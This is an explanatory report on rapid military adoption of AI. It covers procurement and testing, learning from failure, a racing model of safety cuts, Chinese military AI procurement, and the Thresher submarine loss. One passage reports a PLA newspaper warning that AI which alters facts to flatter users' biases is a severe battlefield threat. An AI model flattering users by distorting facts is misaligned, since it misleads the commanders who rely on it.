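# Rapid Military Adoption of AI and Whether Armed Forces Can Learn From Its Failures

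## How armed forces adopt AI and how organisations learn from failure

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks ranging from office correspondence to selecting targets and steering weapons. Most of it is now built on machine learning. Armed forces have tested it for decades, but large-scale daily use is recent. In December 2025 the Pentagon (officially the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million a day by June 2026. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the platform passed two million users in a single week in September 2026.

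Governments want this speed largely because they expect their rivals to move fast. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) attribute the pressure to US-China competition, recent wars and industry lobbying. They also cite the January 2026 memorandum in which the US Secretary of War told his department to become an "AI-first" force.

Every military AI system fails at some rate. A program that labels buildings in satellite pictures might, once in a thousand times, label a food warehouse as an ammunition depot. Somebody has to discover the error, work out why it happens, fix the program and get the fix to every unit that runs it. The learning lag is the time from the first failure or warning until the correction is in use everywhere. Whether armed forces can adopt AI quickly without doing serious damage depends largely on how long this lag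 is and how many buildings they strike during it.

### What armed forces use AI for

The most familiar use is image recognition, in which software trained on labelled pictures picks out vehicles, buildings or people in imagery that analysts have no time to watch. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes decision-support systems as computerised tools that use AI to inform military decisions, including decisions about targets, and notes reports of their use by Israel in Gaza and by both sides in the Russia–Ukraine war. In drones, AI can take over part of an attack when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, which is why Ukraine has invested in it. Command software combines reports and sensor data so that commanders can analyse a battlefield faster. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists this use alongside logistics, training and administration. Office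 chatbots are an administrative use.

AI is usually part of a larger system. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a single weapon may contain several AI components, for tasks such as navigation, pattern recognition and combining sensor data. This complicates any inquiry into what went wrong. They add that precise information about the use of AI in recent wars is scarce, so outsiders can rarely judge how much difference it made.

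Armed forces usually rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes before they have consequences. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this safeguard. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, traces the reliance on numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. It argues that too much trust in computational models can displace the contextual judgement that the law of war requires when commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Automation bias also slows learning, because an operator who accepts a wrong label has no reason to report it, even though that operator was best placed to notice the error.

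### The ordinary path to fielding

Before fielding a system, which means giving it to the units that will use it, most armed forces follow a procurement cycle. Goussac and Boulanin divide this cycle into six phases: assessing the need, writing technical requirements, finding suppliers, choosing one, managing the contract and reviewing the result. Governments designed the cycle for ships and aircraft. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Representatives of the contractors Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months.

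In the United States, acquisition begins with a requirement, a formal statement of what the forces need. The Department of War ordered an overhaul of this step in its November 2025 memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*. A programme office then chooses one of six acquisition pathways and awards a contract. On the software pathway, the office first writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the product, and then developers deliver it in short cycles, starting with a minimal usable version. Chatbots often take a shorter route, because the department buys licences to a commercial platform instead of commissioning a system.

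Testing comes next, and in practice overlaps with development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds:

- Developmental testing, by contractors and the government, gives feedback on a design before production.
- Operational testing, by the government alone, checks whether a system works in realistic conditions.
- Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

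The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes, oversees operational and live-fire tests. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered that office to drop every function not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. In November he ordered the department to reduce test oversight. Programme managers often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO's auditors hold that tests mostly expose optimistic assumptions made years earlier. The auditors want testers involved sooner and more often.

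Machine learning makes testing harder. An aircraft part behaves the same way under the same conditions, so engineers can repeat their measurements. A learned model may do well on test pictures and badly on a new landscape, and its performance can drift as conditions diverge from its training data. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how the Pentagon's rules address these problems. They traced two imaginary programmes through the planning stage of the software pathway: an AI system that recommends targets and, as a control, a flight-planning tool without machine learning. At each point they assessed whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance. The rules covered cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery well, but gave weak or no guidance on governing training data, tracing model versions, drift, and what should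 trigger retraining. The findings rely on the researchers' own reading of documents, and a capable office may do more than the rules require. However, an office that only follows the rules could field a targeting model without deciding how far accuracy can fall before it must act.

The last step is security approval, which the US government calls an Authorization to Operate. Officials check that the software meets cybersecurity standards before it may run on government networks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT passed months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work in August 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* that approval can take up to two years, by which time a model is out of date.

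Slow approval procedures can also delay fixes to software already in use. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO [authority to operate] process". This is one person's recollection, and the officer names no incident, but it suggests that a slow check can prolong the harm from bad systems already in use, even though it keeps some others out.

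### Four steps of learning, and what blocks them

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, wrote that an organisation learns "to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors". *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), published by ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, describes a process that runs from reporting and analysis to planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring whether it works, and stresses that an organisation has to complete every step. For an armed force with many units and suppliers, the essential steps are noticing a failure, explaining it, correcting it, and spreading the correction to other units and agencies.

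Failures go unnoticed when few people are watching. Secrecy reduces the number of people watching because only those with clearance see what a classified system produces. It also keeps out the journalists, academics and legislators who might ask questions. The political scientist Scott Sagan found previously unknown near-accidents with American nuclear weapons while researching *Limits of safety*. He concluded that the parochial interests of people inside the organisations involved limit what those organisations learn from these events.

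Fear of blame discourages people who notice an error from explaining it. Argyris observed that errors become much harder to identify and correct when they could get a person or department into trouble. Subordinates protect themselves by withholding information or sending doctored information upward. Superiors respond by monitoring them more closely, which makes them even more defensive.

Even a unit that is open about its failures may be unable to explain them if the supplier holds the data. Officials told GAO that federal agencies buy AI as a service, with the vendor providing outputs continuously. The agencies GAO examined reported trouble with data rights, technical expertise and continuous evaluation. An office without the training data and logs has to ask the company what went wrong, even though the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

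Staff turnover mostly harms the last step of learning from failure, retaining the lesson. Officers change posts every few years and take with them the memory of why a rule exists. *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last?* (Madsen and Desai, 2024) argues that organisations do not always retain what a failure taught them and may repeat the mistake.

### Corrections that leave the cause in place

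Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two levels of correction. Single-loop learning corrects a deviation without changing the target, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a room that has fallen below 68°F. Double-loop learning means asking whether 68°F is the right setting. In the warehouse example, retraining the model on more pictures of warehouses would be single-loop learning, while asking whether a unit should strike based on such labels at all, or at such a tempo, would be double-loop learning.

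Argyris thought that most organisations suppress the deeper kind of learning without realising it. He described a newspaper whose senior managers competed bitterly and hoped that a new structure and financial information system would cure this. A year later some errors had gone, but the more difficult ones had become part of the new system and were harder to see. He and Schön reported the same pattern in every organisation they had studied, which may reflect how loosely the scheme fits as well as how common the problem is. The distinction is still useful for judging an official response, since a ministry can truthfully announce that it has fixed a fault without changing the policy that made the fault dangerous.

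The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a fault they know about. Her case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had known about the problem with the seals for years, but they patched it with putty, the shuttles kept returning, and managers came to regard the risk as acceptable. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules but found that NASA had followed its decision procedure consistently, so a record of following procedure is weak evidence of safety.

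*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), uses the term "spurious success" for a faulty process that happens to end well. Each space shuttle flight that returned safely with damaged seals was an example of this.

### The arithmetic of the learning lag

A simple product shows how the pace of use and the pace of correction interact:

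*expected failures before correction = uses per day × failure probability per use × learning lag in days*

The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real system.

| Uses per day | Failure probability per use | Learning lag | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 200 days | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 200 days | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 days | 10 |

A force that uses a system twenty times as often has to learn twenty times as fast to hold the total at ten.

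The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, independent failures and equal harm from each. The failure rate changes with drift, or when an enemy discovers how to fool the system. If failures are not independent, the average stays the same but the spread changes. With independent failures, an expected total of ten will usually mean between four and sixteen. When a thousand users run the same model with the same flaw, months may pass without a failure and then dozens may come in one day. The formula also counts a chatbot's error in a leave request and a strike on an occupied house as one failure each, so it only makes sense within a single kind of use.

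Heavier use helps staff notice faults sooner, but it does not equally speed up explaining the faults, correcting them and spreading the corrections. Suppose a system fails on average once in every 1,000 uses, staff report half of the failures, and they recognise a pattern after five reports. On average, ten failures happen before anyone sees the pattern, which takes 200 days at 50 uses a day or ten days at 1,000. If the remaining three steps take another 100 days in both cases, the slower user suffers 5 more failures and the faster one 100 more, for totals of 15 and 110.

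### Who is in a position to notice

People report a much larger share of failures in some settings than in others. In a test, staff know the right answer in advance, record what the system does and are there to find faults, so they may catch an error the same day. But they miss failures that the test doesn't cover. Goussac and Boulanin note that simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways a learning system can fail.

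When AI fails in use against an enemy, its users suffer many of the consequences. A drone crew sees on video that its aircraft has missed, and wants the next one to hit. The enemy also keeps exposing weaknesses. In Ukraine, countermeasures can cancel an advantage within months. Some of these failures still go unnoticed, such as when the software fails to flag a launcher that nobody knew to look for.

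Harm to bystanders takes the longest to discover. If the software mislabels a building and the weapon hits that building exactly, the unit records a success. The people who know about the mistake live where the strike landed, often in territory the attacker cannot visit, and few of them have any way to reach the unit responsible. Inside the unit, secrecy and fear of blame discourage anyone from reviewing the strike. If only one in fifty of these failures is reported, it takes 250 failures to produce the five reports in the earlier example. At 1,000 uses a day, that means 250 days pass before anyone starts to investigate the cause.

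## Rivalry between states and the case for moving fast

Slow adoption can also get soldiers killed, if it leaves them facing an enemy with better weapons. During the 1970s and 1980s the United States developed precision-guided munitions, stealth aircraft and networks linking sensors to weapons, because it feared the Soviet Union's massed armour. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts how a US-led coalition used these technologies against Iraq in 1991 and won the ground war in 100 hours. That was too little time for Iraq to close a gap that had opened over two decades.

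### The argument for fielding first

Advocates of rapid adoption fear that AI will open a gap between states like the one industrialisation opened. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed whole economies as well as weapons. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by 7%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Scharre expects early adopters of AI to gain large advantages too, though more from civilian uses than from military ones.

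A country that waits until war breaks out to adopt military AI may be unable to catch up. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts. Steckler expects that a total war with China would remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles to military AI. But mass production of autonomous drones would still require substitutes for Chinese components that do not yet exist. The armed forces would also have to redesign their doctrine, training and supply chains around the new machines, possibly while losing the war.

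Advocates add that a force learns to use AI only by using it, an idea the Department of War (2026) summed up as "speed wins". They are right up to a point, because heavier use exposes faults sooner and so shortens the lag in learning from them. An army that waits for a perfect system delays getting the information that only users can supply, while a rival that started earlier already has it.

The case for moving fast is weakest in its assumption that faster operations win wars. Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises a warning from the political scientist Michael Horowitz that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

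### How racing can erode safety

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but argues that it is not the same as security. A strong arsenal may deter attacks, but it cannot deter accidents such as software errors. New technologies also soon spread to other countries, many of which Danzig expects to spend less on safety. Each advance therefore adds to the number of complex systems that can fail or interact unexpectedly, including systems the United States does not control. He concludes that the American national security establishment will sometimes "lose control of what it creates", and that keeping humans in the loop will help little.

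Danzig wanted designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start, because fixing a technology after everyone depends on it is very expensive. He did not recommend giving up the competition, and he has since become impatient with the Pentagon's slowness. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said the department needed "to get out of bed" on AI. The two positions are compatible if moving fast includes preparing for accidents.

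Scharre has a similar worry, though he rejects the phrase "arms race". Under the definition he uses, an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, and in 2020 the Pentagon spent only about $5 billion on AI research, or 0.7% of its budget. That figure is old, but his concern about safety does not depend on it. He describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. If each side fears that the other will field AI first, both may cut testing, even though both would be safer if neither did. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety.

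Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case is good evidence that skipping tests can be deadly, but weak evidence about rivalry between states, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and Scharre names no foreign competitor that was forcing the pace.

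The F-35 fighter shows that a slow bureaucracy can rush a stage where haste is dangerous, then lose the saved time at other stages. Its makers began production before the first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's own head of acquisition later called "acquisition malpractice". The aircraft still took 25 years to get from conception to operational deployment.

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre write that the pressure to adopt new weapons quickly is greatest immediately before and during wars, when lives are at stake and commanders will gamble on them. Competition may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany weakened its own forces by moving money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

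*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) links talk of an AI race to lower safety standards and cites Israel's use of undertested AI to recommend targets in Gaza. However, Israel was fighting Hamas, which was not competing with it to develop AI. The case suggests more strongly that war lowers safety standards than that technological rivalry does.

### A model of two racing teams

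In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the race to the bottom mathematically. Their model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they suggest it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and *1 − e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e*, called enmity, measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 (a rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

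Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at *1 − e*, so its expected payoff is *s(1 − e)*.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap, it has to set its own safety just below *s − Δ*. Its AI then works with about that probability, so its expected payoff is almost *s − Δ*.

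Undercutting is worthwhile when *s − Δ > s(1 − e)*, which simplifies to *s > Δ/e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses *s = Δ/e*, or complete safety if *Δ/e* exceeds 1.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the follower would undercut it, because that would yield a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for waiting. With *e* = 1, the leader can go no higher than *s* = 0.2 without being undercut. Doubling the enmity therefore raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

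Luck usually determines the size of the lead. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the paper's formula gives a disaster in two-thirds of races. With five teams, the figure rises to five-sixths because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. The risk falls to one half if there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own.

The model does not include mistaken beliefs, but its formula suggests their effect. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead but thinks its lead is only 0.1 would unnecessarily cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.1. Overestimating a rival can therefore be dangerous even when the rival is far behind.

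Much of the model does not apply to fielding weapons. It describes a single race with a single winner, and it covers only the equilibrium, not how the teams reach it. Armed forces field many systems over decades and can repair or withdraw those that fail, but the teams in the model get only one attempt. They therefore have no chance to learn from failure, and the calculation leaves out the learning lag.

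The model also assumes that failure is a disaster for both sides, whereas a drone that fails in battle normally hurts its owner and helps the enemy. Suppose instead that any failure gives victory to the other side. A follower who waits then wins if the leader's system fails, which has probability *1 − s*. A follower who undercuts wins with a probability just below *s − Δ*. Undercutting is the better choice only if *s − Δ > 1 − s*, or *s > (1 + Δ)/2*. With Δ = 0.2, the leader can choose *s* = 0.6, whether enmity is 0.5 or 1. Competition still keeps safety below its maximum, but the risk of giving the enemy victory now limits how far each side cuts it. Neither version counts harm to bystanders, so a failure that kills civilians without changing the battle lowers neither side's payoff.

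### The incentive to field weapons that work

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which Horowitz traced the effects of autonomous weapons on arms races and the risk of war to their faster operation and reduced human control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) answers the fear of a race to the bottom by arguing that "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well, and commanders dislike losing control of their own forces. Rivalry should therefore reward reliability as well as speed. He notes that difficulty validating AI is one of the main things holding back the American military's adoption of it.

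He is writing mostly about nuclear weapons, where caution is strongest, so the reply may be less convincing for software that ranks targets in a conventional war. He expects caution to vary even for nuclear forces. A government confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to take chances with AI, while a less confident one may automate more. This resembles the racing model, in which a team with a comfortable lead can be careful.

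Horowitz also describes a cycle in how people judge new technology. During the early hype, users overrate it and stop looking for errors. Later the technology improves faster than its reputation, and users trust it too little. A military in the first period may sincerely want reliable weapons and believe it has them.

Horowitz's work on adoption capacity gives another reason to doubt that the first buyer wins. His 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much organisational change it requires. Commercial AI models are cheap by military standards, so organisational change is probably the larger obstacle. Steckler's evidence also suggests this. The American barriers he lists include entrenched cultural norms, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a degraded industrial base. If units need years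 to change how they train and fight, skipping two months of testing does little to bring forward the finished capability. Steckler expects soldiers' trust in AI to determine how widely they use it, so skipping tests could even cause delay. He would modernise the Pentagon's testing and opposes gutting it.

Whether rivalry pushes militaries to make their systems reliable depends mostly on who suffers when a system fails and how soon its owner finds out. The incentive Horowitz describes works when drones miss their targets, but hardly at all when a system mislabels a building, because the unit that strikes the building rarely learns of the mistake. Reliability is also hard to achieve for rare events. Everyone wants missile-warning systems to be accurate, but so few nuclear attacks have taken place that developers have to train and test the systems on simulated ones.

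Militaries that want reliable systems can still cut testing to meet a deadline. The Pentagon wanted the V-22 to fly safely, and its own people were on board, but it skipped two-thirds of the tests for vortex ring state. Armed forces are also used to accidents. According to Scharre, accidents killed over 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Horowitz and Scharre wrote together that militaries have strong reasons to want robust systems, but arguably put safety second when weighing accidents against falling behind a rival.

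The case for speed is strongest for the slow parts of adoption, such as training people, building factories and connecting incompatible systems. It is also strong for early use in tasks where an error does little harm and is easy to notice, such as drafting supply requests. It is much weaker when armed forces save time by cutting testing, because tests produce the same kind of information as use does, before anyone outside the test range can get hurt.

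### What is known about AI in the Chinese military

On this reasoning, how cautious the United States can be depends on how close China is. The best public evidence comes from procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools for tracking ships and submarines, finding targets, making deepfakes and predicting political unrest. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many budgets were small, and deadlines were often only three to six months.

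The large total needs careful reading because the researchers counted any project that might support AI, including data management and virtual reality, and used a language model to help sort the documents. They had no access to classified purchases and found no requests for major weapons. They also say they cannot tell whether the projects produced anything that works. They suggest the small budgets reflect low expectations for each project. The PLA may be buying many cheap experiments to find out which ones fail.

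The PLA is buying many of its AI systems from outside the traditional defence industry. CSET examined 338 of its AI suppliers and found that nearly three-quarters did not report any state ownership. Such companies may respond faster than state-owned ones, although many of the procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues read excluded firms less than three years old.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its AI models for others to download, appears repeatedly in recent procurement notices. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months in 2025, a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement platform carries each day. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later examples from a report by two committees of the US House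 of Representatives. In July 2026 the PLA sought DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" in a cyber training range. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used it.

News agencies have found similar evidence. TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 km/h on support missions. The PLA also requested packs of robot dogs to scout for threats and clear explosives, but DroneXL (2025) notes that Reuters could not confirm that anyone had supplied them. In AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and reports that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models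 to train their own systems. This is solid evidence of research, and it suggests that some PLA researchers still found American models worth learning from.

American officials go further than these documents. A State Department spokesperson, quoted in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, asserted that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. The procurement notices show that military buyers wanted DeepSeek's models, but a contractor can download them without the company's help. The House committees had only "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, by people associated with a PLA cyber unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, judged that China and Russia would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States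 before fielding them. Too little is public about Chinese military testing to confirm or refute this.

Chinese military authors have published concerns about AI's reliability. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that one DeepSeek model sometimes produced high-risk tactical outputs, such as over-aggressive target assignments. According to the Jamestown Foundation, evaluations at defence institutes also found fluctuating response times, results that were hard to reproduce on strained networks, and tests with too few samples. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's official newspaper called AI that alters facts to match its users' biases a "severe threat".

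These warnings compete with pressure from China's leadership. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the newspaper can keep its long-standing promise about the role of human commanders. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that China's leader Xi Jinping called in July for wider military use of AI and autonomous control. It also describes an article in which Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of a PLA engineering university, calls for AI to automate decision-making in real time. Other Chinese scholars in the same journal proposed that people and machines decide together. The articles show that experts disagree, but not which view prevails in the units.

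Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it distrusts the judgement of its own officers. If so, the software's main safeguard is weak, because it relies on those same officers to catch the software's mistakes. A junior officer may also find it safer to follow the software than to overrule it.

The public record supports the claim that China is experimenting widely with military AI and on short deadlines, but it does not show how well the systems work or how many units use them. Nobody can measure the American lead over China from procurement notices, and an American official who treats each notice as a fielded weapon will underestimate that lead.

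### Finding failures without a war

China last fought a large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, so almost none of its serving officers have fought in one. American forces have fought repeatedly since then, but mostly against enemies who could not jam their communications or contest the air as China could. Both militaries would have to learn in peacetime how their AI fails against an equal opponent.

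Trials can reveal common faults but provide little evidence about rare ones. If a system passes 30 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, in conditions like those of a future war. Chinese evaluators' complaint about small samples is therefore serious, and it would apply equally to an American programme that tested as little.

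Exercises against a determined opponent are more revealing, because the opponent looks for weaknesses the developers never considered. They help only if the losing side can report the result honestly, and fear of blame is strong when a commander's new system fails in front of senior officers. Steckler recommends that American forces invest in red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy, and reward users for candid feedback. The PLA needs both too, but its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it has them.

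A force can also study other countries' wars. Russia and Ukraine expose faults in each other's drones every week, and foreign observers can copy many of the fixes. But they mainly see the fixes that lasted, and learn less about the failures that led to them. Millions of civilians also use the same commercial models as the PLA's contractors and find errors in them daily, but these are seldom the errors that matter for choosing targets.

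Rivals could learn from each other's accidents. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, as a forum for sharing information about how armed forces deploy machine learning systems. It would work best for accidents that both sides witness, such as a collision between a drone and a ship, because neither government is likely to disclose a fault that only its own engineers have seen.

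## Two earlier military failures and what was learned from them

The US Navy created a submarine safety programme after the USS Thresher sank, and by 2013 it had gone 50 years without losing a submarine certified under that programme. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days in 2003, and tests of the system were still producing similar incidents in 2017. In both cases, which did not involve machine learning, a service put a new capability into use before it had adapted its procedures and training.

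### The loss of the Thresher

The Thresher was the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarines that the Navy developed during its race with the Soviet Union. Its maximum operating depth was 1,300 feet, according to open sources, compared with 700 feet for earlier designs. On 10 April 1963, after nine months in the shipyard, its crew took it on a deep test dive. It sank about 200 miles off New England, killing all 129 people aboard, including 17 civilians.

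The Navy already knew that the pipe joints it later suspected most could fail. Workers had used a silver alloy to seal about 3,000 joints on the Thresher that were exposed to full sea pressure. Such joints had failed on several submarines, including the Thresher during its first trials. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, which oversaw submarine construction, ordered the Portsmouth shipyard to keep at least one team checking joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, throughout the Thresher's stay. By 29 November the yard had checked 145 of the older joints and rejected 13.8% of them. Five days later it decided not to strip the insulation from other pipes to check more joints, and it told the submarine's captain but not the Bureau.

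Schedule pressure explains part of that decision. The yard had planned six months and 35,000 days of labour, but the work grew to over 100,000 days and the completion date slipped five times. At the pace of those first 145 joints, one team would have needed more than five years to check all 3,000, and ten teams about six months. Researchers writing for the U.S. Naval Institute found that senior officers worried about delay and also believed that any joint that had survived more than 40 dives to full depth must be sound. NASA's managers likewise inferred from past flights that the space shuttle's seals were sound.

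Another U.S. Naval Institute article argues that competition with the Soviet Union may have contributed to the loss. The link is plausible but indirect. The Navy's annual shipbuilding programme grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion in four years, while the limit on the Bureau's civilian staff in Washington fell from 3,800 to 3,100, so fewer people were supervising more work on more complex designs. But the most visible pressure in the decision about the joints was the yard's own completion date.

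A naval court of inquiry concluded that the submarine had probably sunk in three stages:

1. A pipe, joint or hose failed in the engine room and let in seawater.
2. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and cut off propulsion.
3. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the flow.

The court calculated that a four-inch hole at 700 feet lets in about 32 tons of water a minute, while the air system could expel only about 12. Crews had tested that system for just a few seconds at a time in shallow water. When the court ordered a longer test on a sister ship, ice blocked the strainers in the air pipes within about 30 seconds.

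The cause of the Thresher's loss remains uncertain. The U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020) acknowledges that the court could not determine it conclusively. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, the submarine's escort ship heard the hull collapse but did not hear major flooding. Smaller leaks and a failure to pump out enough water may have made the submarine too heavy to recover.

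The Navy acted before it was certain of the cause. It immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and the limit was 500 feet when the court reported. In June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), and on 20 December, just over eight months after the loss, it issued the criteria for certifying a submarine.

### How SUBSAFE works

The programme is meant only to keep water out of a submarine, and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in, as Sullivan (2003) explained to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The Navy draws a boundary around the structures, systems and components critical to those two things. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. The narrow scope helps the Navy apply very strict rules inside the boundary.

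Certification requires "objective quality evidence", which means written records of the work on each critical part, including test results, any approved departure from the rules, and the signature of the worker who did the job. The Navy keeps these records for the submarine's whole life. If the evidence is missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, even if the work was good. The Thresher's pressure test records were so poor that the court struggled to tell which joints the yard had tested.

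Auditors examine a sample of the records and the installed equipment before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea. They also audit the shipyards, the contractors, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters.

Three separate offices control certification. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. Any of them can halt a certification until the others resolve its concern, so a manager with a deadline cannot drop a test alone. At Portsmouth in 1962, the same yard was responsible for finishing the Thresher on time and for deciding when to stop checking joints.

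The Navy also controls changes made after certification. Under a procedure called re-entry control, anyone about to work on a certified system must first record what they will do and which standard applies. Afterwards they test the system and sign for the result. The Navy regularly checks for wear and ageing in parts that nobody has worked on.

### The record since 1963, and its price

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. Orzalli, a former chairman of the SUBSAFE oversight committee, counted no losses of certified submarines in the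 programme's first 50 years. The improvement is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not account for all of it, because submarines and their crews' training changed in many other ways after 1915.

The Navy accepted delays, among other burdens, to achieve this record. The 500-foot limit kept the Thresher's sister ships to less than half their designed depth, and the court advised keeping the limit until the Navy had reassessed each submarine. Sullivan gave no figure for the total delay. Some of the burden is permanent, since every repair inside the boundary needs records and tests, and a submarine leaving a major overhaul has to pass one review before sea trials and another before unrestricted operations.

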